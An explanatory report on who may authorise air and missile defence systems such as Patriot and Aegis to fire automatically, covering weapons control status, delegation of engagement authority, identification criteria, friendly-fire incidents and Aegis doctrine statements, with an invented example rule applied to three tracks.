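# Authority to switch air and missile defence systems into automatic engagement modes

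## How air defence weapons come to fire by themselves

Air and missile defence systems use radar to find aircraft, missiles, rockets and drones, and shoot them down before they reach a ship, a base or a city. Crews of several systems now in service can select an automatic mode, in which the system fires at targets that meet preset criteria without a person approving the shot, unless a person stops it. Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory invented the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. Radars and fire control have improved since then, but the operating principle is the same, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

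A commander with such a system runs a risk with either setting. In automatic mode, the system may shoot at a friendly aircraft or an airliner that happens to meet the criteria before the crew notices the mistake, but if the crew must approve each shot, a missile may arrive while the operator is still deciding. *JP 3-01, Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the air defence manual for all the US armed services, treats this as a trade-off for the commander, who weighs confidence in an identification against the consequences of getting it wrong. It gives the example of an attack by many aircraft and cruise missiles at once, some of which might carry weapons of mass destruction. The commander may then have to accept weaker identification, and more danger to friendly aircraft, to keep even one attacker from getting through.

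Mistakes have happened in both settings. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's study of the incidents, put much of the blame on the Army's naive trust in the system's automation. In 1988, the crew of the warship USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, although the ship's Aegis system had correctly shown it climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency.

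Whether a weapon fires depends on its mode and its crew's permission to fire. The two are easy to confuse, but an officer can change either without changing the other.

### The steps of an engagement

An engagement begins when the radar sends out radio energy and detects what an object reflects. A single return is weak evidence, so software or an operator has to evaluate the returns before they become a track, the digital representation of one object that everyone in the defence can refer to. Errors can occur even at this stage. Before the F-18 was hit, radar interference had produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist.

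The next step is identification, which sorts tracks into friendly, hostile, neutral and unknown. *JP 3-01* describes two methods. Positive identification uses evidence about the object itself, such as a visual sighting, its electronic emissions, where it took off or a coded radio reply. Procedural identification uses behaviour, so an aircraft that keeps to the agreed route, height and time counts as friendly, and one that breaks the rules may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it.

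Some weapons skip most of this. The software of Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships at close range, checks whether an object is coming nearer, whether its path will hit the ship and whether its speed is within set limits. It does not check whose object it is. Forces generally protect friendly and civilian aircraft by loading the aircraft's flight paths into air defence systems during operations and marking out zones where it is safe to shoot.

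Aegis and Patriot can also assign identities automatically. *JP 3-01* says this saves work and time when the sky is crowded, but warns that it can lead to fire on friends or civilians, or protect an enemy that the computer has labelled a friend. The U.S. Air Force's doctrine, *Counterair Operations*, calls for great caution with autonomous identification for the same reason.

When several threats are in the air, a person or the system has to rank them. Close-in guns generally engage the most imminent threat first. Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, first estimates where each rocket is likely to land, since one that will fall in an empty field may not be worth an interceptor. The person or system then chooses the launcher, the type of missile and the number of rounds. The options can also include jammers and other electronic countermeasures, which disrupt the attacker's guidance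 without destroying anything.

After the weapon fires, the radar shows whether the target is still there. If time allows, a crew can wait for that result before launching again. This practice, called shoot-look-shoot, saves interceptors.

These systems follow fixed rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, pointed out in an April 2026 paper that systems such as Aegis and Patriot use if-then code, so a given input produces a given output and engineers can trace why afterwards. When such a system fires at the wrong object, the fault therefore usually lies in the data it received, the criteria somebody set, or a situation nobody foresaw when setting them.

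### What a person does in each mode

In manual mode, the radar and its software supply the tracks. People decide what each track is and which to deal with first, pick the weapon, fire it and judge the result.

In semi-automatic mode the computer also does much of that work. It proposes an identity for each detected object, ranks the threats and prepares an engagement. The operator adds information the computer lacks, such as that a friendly raid is on its way home, and the launcher fires only if the operator approves the shot.

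In automatic mode, the computer carries the sequence through to firing. Beforehand, a commander decides to activate the mode and somebody sets the criteria. During the engagement, the operator watches and can intervene.

The two computer-assisted modes can look almost identical on a console, with the same radar picture and ranked list of threats. But if an operator who is distracted, overloaded or unsure does nothing, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode and can fire in automatic mode. The operator's job changes too. Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less human control*, a 2021 study of 28 air defence systems by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, describes how operators have gradually gone from active controllers to passive supervisors, with few tasks but very hard ones.

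A crew's ability to intervene after firing depends partly on the weapon and partly on the order it receives. A Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight, but nobody can stop a gun's shells once they are fired. In US usage, "cease engagement" stops the firing sequence against one target but lets missiles already in the air continue. Only "hold fire", an emergency order, requires the crew to stop those missiles too, if the equipment allows it.

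Writers use different labels for these modes. SIPRI calls a system human-in-the-loop when the operator must approve the launch and human-on-the-loop when the operator supervises and can abort. Bode and Watts use only "manual" and "automatic", and their manual mode includes what this report calls semi-automatic. A mode may also apply to only one class of target. For example, the Patriot batteries involved in the 2003 F-18 loss were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles.

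Outsiders know much less about how often crews use each mode. SIPRI found too little information for a detailed comparison. It assumed that close-in guns normally run in automatic mode because they are the last line of defence, and that the choice of mode for Patriot and Iron Dome depends on the threat and the circumstances.

### Permission to fire

Rules of engagement are orders stating when and how a force may use its weapons. A competent military authority issues them, and everyone on the operation must follow them. In a US operation, the first set normally comes from higher headquarters or an existing plan. The commander in the theatre puts the rules into effect and tries to foresee when they will need changing as the fighting develops, while military lawyers check them against US and international law. The rules do not take away the right of self-defence, which U.S. Air Force doctrine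 describes as inherent in all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures. Whether a unit may use that right to defend others depends on its instructions.

Rules of engagement are too general to tell a missile crew what to do about the track on its screen. For that, commanders use the weapons control status, a standing order saying which aircraft or missiles a unit may fire at. *JP 3-01* defines three:

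- Weapons free is the least restrictive. A unit may fire at any target that it has not positively identified as friendly under the current rules of engagement.
- Weapons tight is the normal status. A unit may fire only at targets that it has identified as hostile under the current rules of engagement.
- Weapons hold is the most restrictive. A unit may fire only in self-defence or when proper higher authority orders it to.

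These definitions come from the 2017 edition. The US Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* dates that edition's successor to 6 April 2023. The US National Academies give the same three statuses for weapons used against small drones, but describe them as the rules of engagement in air defence. This common shorthand is slightly misleading, since a commander sets the status on the basis of the rules and can change it without changing the rules.

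The difference between weapons free and weapons tight is that a unit may fire at an unidentified aircraft under free but not under tight. Under weapons hold, it may fire at one only if it is ordered to or is itself threatened. Under both free and tight, a unit directly threatened by a missile may normally engage it, whoever launched it. A commander can also set different statuses for aircraft and ballistic missiles, or for different weapons and blocks of airspace. Delegation determines who holds that power and how far down the chain of command it may pass.

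None of the three definitions specifies the machine's mode. A Patriot battery can be in semi-automatic mode under weapons free, in which case its crew may shoot at unknown aircraft but must approve every launch. It can also be in automatic mode under weapons tight, in which case its fire complies with the order only as long as the criteria in its computer match that order. US forces generally pass a change of status by voice and text chat rather than over the data link that connects their systems, so a person has to receive the order and make sure the machine's settings agree with it.

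A mismatch of this sort caused the loss of the F-18. A battalion-level officer told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

### Why silence does not make an aircraft hostile

Under weapons free, anything not known to be friendly can be fired on, so it matters greatly how friendly forces identify themselves. They usually do this through a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A transmitter on the ground or on a ship sends a coded radio query, and a device on the friendly aircraft, called a transponder, recognises the query and automatically sends back the right answer.

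A correct reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing or incorrect reply does little to show that it is hostile. It could also be an airliner, whose civil transponder does not answer the encrypted military query, or a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed or whose crew has loaded the wrong code or switched the set off. The fault may also lie in the equipment that sent the query. SIPRI notes in its survey that in practice IFF can positively identify only friendly targets. Close-in guns seldom have IFF at all.

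An aircraft that does not answer an IFF query can be more likely to be friendly than hostile. Suppose that 200 friendly aircraft cross a battery's sector in a day and that the IFF exchange fails for one in a hundred of them. If one enemy aircraft also crosses that day without answering, two of the three silent aircraft are friendly. Generally, the more completely one side controls the air, the larger the share of silent aircraft that are its own, and US forces in recent wars have usually controlled the air.

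For this reason, US doctrine keeps "unknown" as a separate category for aircraft and ships that IFF and other techniques have not shown to be hostile, friendly or neutral, but that the defence must keep tracking. Commanders set in advance what further evidence is needed to classify an unknown as hostile. These identification criteria matter even more in automatic mode, because no operator has to agree with the result before the weapon fires.

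### Five systems and how widely others like them have spread

The five systems in the table differ in what they protect and in how much their automatic modes do. C-RAM stands for counter-rocket, artillery and mortar. Its gun is the Land-based Phalanx, which the U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) lists among the Army's current short-range defences. The entries on automatic fire for Phalanx, Aegis and Iron Dome are based on SIPRI, and the one for Patriot is based on Hawley.

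| System | What it defends | Against what | What its automatic mode does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | The ship that carries it | Missiles and other fast objects at close range | Fires at objects on course to hit the ship, within set speed limits |
| C-RAM | Bases and other fixed sites on land | Rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds | Applies Phalanx's automatic tracking and firing to projectiles heading for the site |
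| Patriot | Air bases, cities, ports and troops | Aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles | Fires at tracks it classifies as threats unless the operator halts the engagement |
| Aegis | The ship and the fleet around it | Aircraft, anti-ship missiles and ballistic missiles | Engages without further approval; navies keep the full mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles |
| Iron Dome | Towns and other sites in Israel | Rockets and missiles | Predicts where each one will land and can fire at those that threaten a defended area |

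The Dutch peace organisation PAX's report *Increasing Complexity* (2023) notes that defences against incoming projectiles, such as Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart Goalkeeper, have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than autonomous weapons in general. C-RAM and Iron Dome also fit that description, since the projectiles they intercept, such as mortar rounds, carry no people. Patriot and Aegis do not, because they also engage aircraft with people on board, and the best-known disasters involve those two systems.

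Automatic air defence systems are common. SIPRI counted at least 89 countries that had them in 2017, 63 of which had more than one type, and Bode and Watts still used the figure of 89 in 2021. Far fewer countries build them; the United States had produced 11 different systems and Russia eight. The count includes semi-automatic systems, and it covers ownership, not how many countries let the systems fire without approval. Most governments publish little about whether they allow this or on whose authority.

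There are four competing views on how commanders should hold the authority to switch on automatic fire. The first is that the commander decides in advance, by setting the criteria and approving the responses, and the later shot only carries out that decision. The second is that the duty to protect the crew requires a commander to have automatic defences ready whenever an attack may come too fast for people to meet it. The third, which Hawley's experience with Patriot supports, is that automatic fire should be rare and that a higher headquarters should authorise it. The fourth is that a person must judge each engagement, knowing enough about the system and the situation to be able to refuse the shot.

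## Who may authorise firing, and what changes that authority

The four views disagree about how to hold a power that US forces already divide among several commanders. Engagement authority, the power to order or permit fire at a particular target or class of targets, starts with the joint force commander, who leads the land, sea and air forces in an operation. It can pass down through as many as five levels to a fire unit, the smallest element that can carry out an engagement, such as a Patriot battery or a ship. How far it passes depends mainly on the type of target and how close the enemy is to attacking.

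The fullest public account of this chain is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (*JP 3-01*, 2017). The Joint Staff does not post the 2023 edition openly; its public web page, *Joint Publications Operations Series*, lists only *JP 3-0* and refers readers to a site that requires a military access card. The 2017 text is probably still right in outline, because when the U.S. Air Force compared its own doctrine with the new edition, it adopted only changes in wording, such as "Countering Indirect Fire" in place of the older name for C-RAM. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory on protecting airfields, describes the same chain and instruments of control.

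Doctrine of this kind is official advice, and a commander may depart from it. A crew must follow the orders for its own operation: the rules of engagement, the area air defence plan and the special instructions that accompany the daily orders for aircraft.

### From the joint force commander to the battery

The joint force commander appoints an area air defence commander, usually the officer who runs the force's air operations, and normally delegates engagement authority to that officer. The area air defence commander writes the air defence plan, including the engagement procedures for every defensive weapon, and directs the defence once fighting starts. The joint force commander approves the plan, the list of places to defend and the criteria for calling an aircraft hostile. The area air defence commander may delegate engagement authority further, but must specify the conditions and limits.

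In a large theatre, the area air defence commander can divide the airspace into regions, and the regions into sectors, if the joint force commander agrees. Each region or sector has its own commander, who holds whatever authority the level above has granted. A sector commander may work from a control centre on land, a warship or, in some circumstances, a radar aircraft.

The US Army owns the Patriot batteries but does not run regional or sector command posts, so it places a fire control officer in any post whose area includes Army missile units. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Antiair Warfare* (2021), this officer gives all fire control orders to the Army units below. The officer deals with the tactical director at the battalion's command post, and the battalion deals with its batteries. A battalion may hold engagement authority. If a higher commander holds it, the battalion may still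 choose which battery fires.

The level of command that can authorise firing may depend on the kind of target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give an example in which missile batteries decide whether to fire at ballistic missiles, the lowest short-range units decide about cruise missiles and drones, and authority to fire at enemy aircraft normally stays with the sector commander or higher. This is probably because a ballistic missile leaves little time to decide and has nobody on board, while an aircraft is slower and may turn out to be friendly or an airliner.

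Authority also passes to lower-level commanders as war approaches. In a theatre with no fighting, the senior US commander may allow only the area air defence commander to approve fire at threats entering friendly airspace. Once hostilities are imminent or under way, the joint force commander may approve delegating that authority to regional and sector commanders.

Official advice differs on how far to delegate. For the air battle in general, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise a command post to keep engagement authority as long as it can manage the fighting adequately. For ballistic missile defence, where decisions take minutes at most, they advise placing that authority at the lowest practical level. The U.S. Air Force advisory applies the "lowest practical level" standard to all air defence authorities, which encourages commanders to delegate more.

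Some weapons are partly outside this chain. C-RAM units usually answer to the operations centre of the base they protect, and the US Air Force assigns their task to the ground commander rather than the area air defence commander. The individual services normally control Phalanx and similar short-range weapons, in coordination with the region or sector. A naval force has its own air and missile defence commander, who fits the ships' defence into the wider plan. By contrast, the authority to fire the interceptors that protect US territory against long-range ballistic missiles comes from the President.

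In NATO and other multinational operations, each government decides how much authority over its units to give the multinational commander, who may also be the joint force commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell US air defence commanders to expect no more than tactical control of allied units (the power to direct them in particular tasks), and quite possibly less. Allies may also interpret "tactical control" differently. Some governments attach caveats that bar their forces from certain operations. US units follow the multinational commander's rules of engagement if the Secretary of Defense authorises it, and they keep their right of self-defence. Because a missile engagement leaves no time for governments to consult each other, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend settling these agreements beforehand.

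### Identifying, committing and engaging

Before a unit fires, someone has to use three powers. One is identification authority, the power to assign an identity, such as friendly or hostile, to an unknown track. The area air defence commander sets the identification policy and usually leaves the tactical level to carry it out, provided that the people there can do so in real time.

Commit authority lets an officer order preparations for an engagement, such as sending a fighter to intercept an aircraft or telling a battery to track and target it. Permitting the shot requires engagement authority. The joint force commander may let a sector commander commit weapons while keeping engagement authority at a higher level, so that a junior officer does not widen the conflict by accident. Even when one unit holds both powers, the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat the decision to engage as separate from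 the decision to commit.

In semi-automatic mode, a battery can prepare to fire and then wait for a decision to engage. Automatic mode can remove that pause, so the order to prepare may be the last human step. This happened in 2003, when an order to bring Patriot launchers to ready led directly to the loss of the F-18.

The three authorities do not include choosing the machine's mode, but they seem to imply that an officer should switch on automatic fire only against targets for which he or she already holds engagement authority, because nobody will seek further permission before launch. This is an inference, and the orders for a particular operation may reserve the choice of mode to someone more senior.

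### Warnings, statuses and orders

The area air defence commander runs the battle with three instruments and may delegate authority over each of them.

Air defence warning conditions indicate how likely an attack is. White means an attack by aircraft or missiles is improbable, yellow that it is probable, and red that it is imminent or in progress. The area air defence commander sets the baseline condition for the whole force and can declare one condition for ballistic missiles and another for aircraft and cruise missiles. Regional and sector commanders may declare a higher condition for their own areas but not a lower one.

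A red warning does not authorise anyone to fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against making any specific action automatic when the warning condition changes. Commanders should consider whether to ready more weapons, move units, launch aircraft, alter the engagement criteria or change the weapons control status. They also have to consider fatigue, since crews cannot stay at high alert indefinitely.

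The area air defence commander sets the weapons control status (free, tight or hold) for a particular area and time. For example, the commander can set a small weapons-free zone around an important government site while keeping the surrounding airspace at tight or hold.

Fire control orders direct or stop fire during a battle. "Engage" directs or authorises a unit to fire on a designated target. "Cease engagement" and the emergency order "hold fire" both stop fire, but only "hold fire" applies to missiles already in flight. The 2017 manual treats "cease engagement" as equivalent to "cease fire". A commander can use these orders to make exceptions to the standing status. An "engage" order from the proper authority permits a unit to fire even under weapons hold, and "cease engagement" can protect an aircraft that could otherwise be fired on under weapons free.

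A watch officer at the area, regional or sector command post sends out new firing orders for Patriot crews. The Army fire control officer relays them to the battalion, which passes them to the batteries. If one command post temporarily hands its authority to another, both command posts and the units below them acknowledge the transfer, and they do so again when the authority returns. Changes to the meaning of "hostile" go out as amendments to the special instructions and the rules of engagement.

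Authority to fire also depends on where the target is. Commanders divide the airspace into weapons engagement zones, each normally assigned to one kind of weapon. The U.S. Marine Corps does not let missile units fire into a fighter engagement zone unless they have positively identified the target as hostile, a higher authority has identified or assigned it, or they are defending themselves. In a joint engagement zone, fighters and missile units engage targets in the same airspace. Commanders are supposed to set one up only when they trust the shared radar picture, though an attack by low-flying cruise missiles may lead them to accept more risk to their own pilots. A unit may also need specific permission to send an interceptor across a national border.

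### What counts as evidence that a track is hostile

Both weapons free and weapons tight depend on what a unit knows about the track. The area air defence commander drafts the identification criteria, and the joint force commander approves them. Staffs arrange the criteria as a logic tree, with a series of tests for each track. Staffs may have to revise the tree when the operation enters a new phase or the rules of engagement change.

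The best evidence is positive identification. This includes IFF replies, visual sightings, authenticated voice reports that match a radar contact, and readings from sensors that recognise an aircraft's type without its cooperation.

When such evidence is missing, operators can fall back on procedural identification. For this, planners separate airspace users by area, height, heading, time and manoeuvre. For example, a pilot returning from a raid may have to follow a narrow corridor at a set height and speed.

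Positive identification often depends on working equipment, and procedural identification requires the pilot and the battery to have the same current instructions. A friendly pilot who follows yesterday's corridor may look like an attacker. Enemy aircraft may also follow a raid home and look like part of it, so commanders sometimes station fighters along the return route to check for them. U.S. Marine Corps planners also prepare "lame duck" procedures for aircraft that return damaged or without a working radio or IFF, because these aircraft can break several rules through no fault of the pilot.

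Operators can also identify aircraft by formation assessment, in which they apply what they know about one track to others that seem to be flying in support of it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this guilt by association and warn that it raises the risk of firing on friends and of protecting enemies. It can save time against a large raid, but a single wrong identity may spread to a whole group.

Operators can identify missiles by speed and height more reliably than they can identify aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise that the rules of engagement should normally allow units to fire at ballistic and cruise missiles as soon as they detect them, because of the missiles' distinctive flight profiles, the warheads they might carry and the short time available. Immediate fire is easier to justify against ballistic missiles, since many cruise missiles fly at speeds that aircraft also reach.

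Civil aircraft, including those operated by an enemy country, may use an international air corridor until the proper authority closes the route and notifies pilots. The air defence plan, the airspace plan and the rules of engagement must therefore be consistent about these corridors. Small drones are hard to identify because many friendly ones have no IFF and look the same as the enemy's.

The exact thresholds that crews use are mostly secret. ALSSA, the US military centre that writes tactics manuals shared by the services, has a manual covering combat identification in the air, but keeps the manual's air and missile defence appendices on a classified network (ALSSA, 2023).

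### Status and mode are separate settings

The second column of the table below gives the doctrine. The last two columns are inferences from the mode definitions and assume that the unit already holds engagement authority for the target.

| Weapons control status | Permitted targets (doctrine) | Semi-automatic mode (inference) | Automatic mode (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Any target not positively identified as friendly | The crew may approve fire at unknown and hostile tracks | The system can fire at unknown and hostile tracks that meet its criteria, unless someone stops it |
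| Tight | Only targets identified as hostile | The crew may approve fire only at hostile tracks | Fire complies with the status only if the criteria exclude unknown tracks |
| Hold | None, except in self-defence or on the order of proper higher authority | The crew refuses every shot outside these exceptions | The crew must limit the criteria to these exceptions or leave the mode |

An unidentified aircraft has the least protection when a system is in automatic mode under weapons free, because no operator has to decide that the aircraft is hostile or approve the shot. Under weapons tight, the protection depends on how the track is labelled hostile. If the system assigns identities by itself, it may fire on an aircraft that no person has assessed and still comply with weapons tight.

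The crew also needs to know whether it must ask before firing. Under centralised control, a higher command post must approve each engagement, even when the status and the rules of engagement already allow it. Under decentralised control, the unit applies the status and the rules itself, and the higher post steps in only to assign targets, prevent two units from firing at the same one, or protect friendly aircraft. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, forces normally use centralised control against aircraft. The U.S. Marine Corps wants planners to aim for decentralised control in most situations because it lets units react faster.

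Automatic fire fits poorly with centralised control, since the system can launch before anyone has asked a higher commander for permission. The commander could avoid this problem by approving a whole class of targets in advance. This is much easier for ballistic missiles than for aircraft, which need individual identification.

### When a battery loses contact

If enemy action, jamming or a fault cuts all of a missile unit's links to headquarters (voice, data link and text chat), the unit begins autonomous operations. Its commander then takes full responsibility for controlling the weapons and may engage hostile targets without asking permission, but must still follow the existing rules of engagement, the last weapons control status and any earlier directives. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 was close to this position. According to the UK Ministry of Defence,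 it could reach its battalion headquarters only by a radio relay through a nearby battery.

In an invented example, a Patriot battery is defending an air base near a hostile border. The warning condition is yellow, and the weapons control status is tight for both aircraft and ballistic missiles. The battery may engage ballistic missiles on its own authority but must ask the sector commander before engaging aircraft. Its crew is using semi-automatic mode.

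At 01:40, intelligence shows the enemy preparing to launch missiles, and the area air defence commander declares red. The crew readies the launchers, but the rules on what it may fire at have not changed. At 01:45, the area air defence commander changes the status for ballistic missiles to free. The status for aircraft stays at tight because friendly aircraft are returning from a raid. The Army fire control officer at the sector post passes the change to the battalion, which passes it to the battery. The battery commander's orders allow automatic fire at ballistic missiles, so he selects automatic mode for that class only.

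Five minutes later, an aircraft appears outside the return corridor and does not answer the IFF query. Under the criteria for this operation, this makes it unknown, not hostile, so the battery may not fire. If it came from an enemy airfield and dived towards the base, it would meet the criteria for hostile, but the battery would still have to ask the sector commander unless it was acting in self-defence.

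At 01:55, the battery loses its data link. The battery commander can still reach the battalion by radio, so he still has to ask before firing on aircraft. Then the radio and chat fail too. The weapons control status remains free for ballistic missiles and tight for aircraft, so the unknown aircraft is still protected. But if it meets the criteria for hostile, the commander can now order the shot without asking anyone.

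At 02:00, the sector post establishes that the aircraft is a damaged bomber from the friendly raid. It orders the battery not to engage, but the message cannot get through. The battery has also lost the other units' radar tracks and identifications, so its commander has less information than he had ten minutes earlier, even though he now has more authority to fire.

The rule on autonomous operations establishes who decides, but not which mode the crew should use. The U.S. Marine Corps requires operation orders to specify actions and procedures for units that lose contact. An order could, for example, let an isolated battery keep using automatic fire against ballistic missiles but require a person to approve every shot at an aircraft.

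## The view that the commander decides in advance

This view holds that a commander who approves a rule for automatic fire has decided every shot that follows from it. If so, the commander must answer for each result, including the ones nobody wanted.

*Machines Under Command*, an essay published in The American Mind by the Claremont Institute, a conservative US think tank, bases this argument on the weapons control status. A crew under weapons free does not ask permission for every shot, because the commander made the controlling judgement when setting the status. The essay would extend this arrangement to autonomous weapons. A commander who sets a permissive status for a machine "owns the consequences", just as he would for a battery with a human crew. If something goes wrong, a status also has the advantage over an algorithm that a known officer set it.

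The status would be less permissive where targets are harder to tell apart. The essay contrasts the streets of Tehran with a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait, where the warships are large and there is little civilian traffic. One reply to critics who doubt that commanders can be trusted with this choice is that commanders already make it for human crews, and their mistakes already kill civilians.

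Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, proposed a more careful version of this view in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). Under his principles, only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill someone, and switching on a weapon that will choose its own targets counts as such a decision. The weapon may then finish the sequence without supervision, but the people who started it remain responsible.

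Work thinks a general requirement for live supervision would backfire. He gives the example of a bomb that releases 40 submunitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds. Supervising them all would take 40 operators, and commanders might turn to cruder weapons instead. But he also says that whoever authorises the weapon must know enough about its performance, the intended target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present. If nobody can be sure how a step will turn out, he says, people must take responsibility for that uncertainty too.

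The best argument for this view is probably that people make better decisions when they have time. Officers who write a rule in advance can consult intelligence reports, take legal advice and test the result. Work blames the USS Vincennes disaster on overloaded commanders and thinks better automation might have prevented it.

The comparison with weapons control status is weak in one respect, however, because a status does not set the machine's mode. Weapons hold therefore cannot guarantee that a person would authorise each engagement in Tehran, although The American Mind says it would. Under weapons free, a human crew still looks at the track before firing, so the commander shares the judgement with the crew. In automatic mode nobody has to look, so the commander's rule must also cover the judgements the crew would have made. Such a rule has to be much more detailed than "free" or "tight",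 and Aegis lets a captain write one.

### How Aegis stores a captain's decisions

An Aegis warship's main radar can follow more than 100 objects at once. A computer called Command and Decision compares each track with the ship's doctrine statements, which are if-then rules that the crew enters at a console. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a paper she wrote at the Naval War College as a US Navy commander, lists the characteristics that a statement can use:

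- geometry, meaning range, bearing, altitude and position on a grid
- movement, meaning course, speed, whether the object is approaching, and how close it will pass
- the identity that the crew or the system has assigned
- the reply, if any, to an IFF query
- category, meaning air, surface or underwater

The "then" part of the statement determines how much of the engagement the computer handles. Aegis has four settings.

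| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Supplies the tracks | Direct the engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Complete the engagement and decide to fire |
| Auto SM | Does more of the preparation | Take a deliberate action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Carries the engagement through to launch | Nothing more, if the weapons are live, though a person can intervene |

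Only Auto-Special is an automatic mode in the sense used here. Despite its name, Auto SM is semi-automatic. A captain can also use Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, since the missiles may give less warning.

Captain Pete Galluch, who then commanded the Navy's Aegis Training and Readiness Center, described how crews prepare these statements. Work starts months before a deployment. A doctrine review board, made up of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work with Aegis, studies the expected missions, the region and the intelligence on likely threats. It recommends a set of statements, and the captain approves them. Montgomery adds that the crew should update them when the ship moves to another region, where the threats may differ.

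Crews sort the doctrine statements into non-saturation doctrine, for when operators can examine each threat, and saturation doctrine, for an attack with more missiles or aircraft than they can handle. The captain can have a whole package of statements ready to activate with one button, so the crew has to check beforehand how they overlap.

When the ship arrives in its operating area, the crew activates the statements with the weapons locked, to see whether any normal traffic would trigger them. The weapons are locked by a fire inhibit switch, which a sailor operates with a key. While the switch's light is red, the hardware blocks electrical power to the launchers, so even a badly written statement cannot launch a missile. Turning the key changes the light to green and makes the weapons live.

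Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine. He or she can delegate this power to the tactical action officer, who runs the watch in the ship's combat centre, but must do so in written orders. Activating a prepared statement takes seconds. To withdraw permission, the crew can deactivate the statement or turn the key back to red. Turning the key also stops launches that the crew wants. If a missile has already launched, the crew can order it to destroy itself.

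In a demonstration on a simulator, Galluch's sailors completed a manual engagement in well under a minute. An engagement took less than half as long in Semi-Auto and only a few seconds in Auto-Special. Even in Auto-Special, the tactical action officer kept the light red until Galluch ordered the change to green, then turned the key back as soon as the missile launched. When a crew works like this, a person still acts just before the launch. But turning the key permits fire at everything that matches an active statement, rather than at the single track a person approves in Semi-Auto.

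Galluch said he was comfortable sailing in the Gulf for months with doctrine inactive, as long as it was tested and ready. A crew can deal with one or two threats by hand. He would want Auto-Special when the ten or twelve people on watch were also controlling fighters, fighting small boats and facing cruise missiles from several directions.

The operators Montgomery interviewed were more reluctant, and many did not think a captain's approval of a rule was enough. They thought a person, specifically the commanding officer, should always make the decision to use lethal force. They also did not trust Aegis enough to let it fire under supervision alone, partly because they did not fully understand how the doctrine statements interacted. Montgomery found that the Navy deliberately put a human step before launch, both in the statements and through the key. She regards this step as increasingly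 dangerous because supersonic missiles leave so little time.

The view fits Aegis much better than it fits Patriot in 2003. An Aegis captain, who usually has many years of experience at sea, approves rules written for a particular voyage. Galluch had served for 18 years before he took command of a destroyer. Patriot crews in 2003 could choose among a handful of modes, but engineers had written the rules for those modes years earlier. A 22-year-old second lieutenant, fresh from training, made the decision in the first of that year's friendly fire shootings. An officer in that position can choose to trust the engineers' rules but has had almost no part in setting them.

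### Orders for the crew

Doctrine statements control what the computer does. The captain writes battle orders to tell the crew how he or she intends to fight the ship. The Navy's Surface Warfare Officers School taught future captains to write these orders. A set of its slides dates from the 1990s or later (one slide, *Battle Orders References*, cites a tactical note from 1994), so current practice may differ in detail.

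According to the slide *Battle Orders*, the orders should cover at least the captain's approach to fighting, the choice of equipment modes, communications inside the ship, and any differences between the ship and its class manual. They should also state how much freedom the tactical action officer has to release weapons. Another slide, *Ship Systems Configuration*, recommends grouping weapon settings into numbered postures, with an additional "tactical" posture for heightened readiness.

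Battle orders can include pre-planned responses, which are sets of actions that the captain approves beforehand and the crew carries out at once when a named threat appears. The school recommended them for ships that might have to go from peace to combat very quickly. In an invented example, the ship's sensors pick up the homing radar of an anti-ship missile. The watch turns the ship, launches decoys and activates the saturation package, and the tactical action officer turns the key to green. Nobody waits for the captain, who may be asleep, because the captain approved each step before the ship sailed.

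Such a response links the machine's mode to the crew's permission to fire and leaves a written record of what the captain approved. The slide *Fighting Notebook* recommends keeping other useful papers with the orders, including a summary of the rules of engagement, timelines for each threat and a checklist for reconfiguring equipment.

The captain's superiors may know less about these rules. SWOS's *Battle Orders Who Evaluates Them?* told students that their battle group commander might review their orders, but that commanders had not always done so. The Navy's training group would go through a checklist, and the ship's own officers and watch teams were supposed to do the most thorough review. A rule prepared this way is clearly the captain's decision, but less clearly that of the admiral who delegated engagement authority, if the admiral never read it.

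### One rule, three tracks

Suppose a captain expects missiles from a hostile coast to the north-west and approves the following statement, which is invented and much simpler than a real one.

If a track is in the air, within 15 nautical miles, on a bearing between west and north, below 1,000 feet, faster than 500 knots and on course to pass within one nautical mile of the ship, and if it has given no friendly IFF reply and its identity is unknown or hostile, then engage it in Auto-Special.

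Three tracks come within range while the statement is active and the key is at green.

| Condition | Cruise missile | Airliner | Friendly fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the air | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Within 15 nautical miles | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Bearing 270° to 360° | 310° | 300° | 325° |
| Below 1,000 feet | 50 feet | **12,000 feet** | 800 feet |
| Faster than 500 knots | 600 knots | **350 knots** | 520 knots |
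| Will pass within 1 nautical mile | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| No friendly IFF reply | None | None: civil transponder | None: transponder has failed |
| Unknown or hostile | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Result | Aegis fires | Aegis does not fire | Aegis fires |

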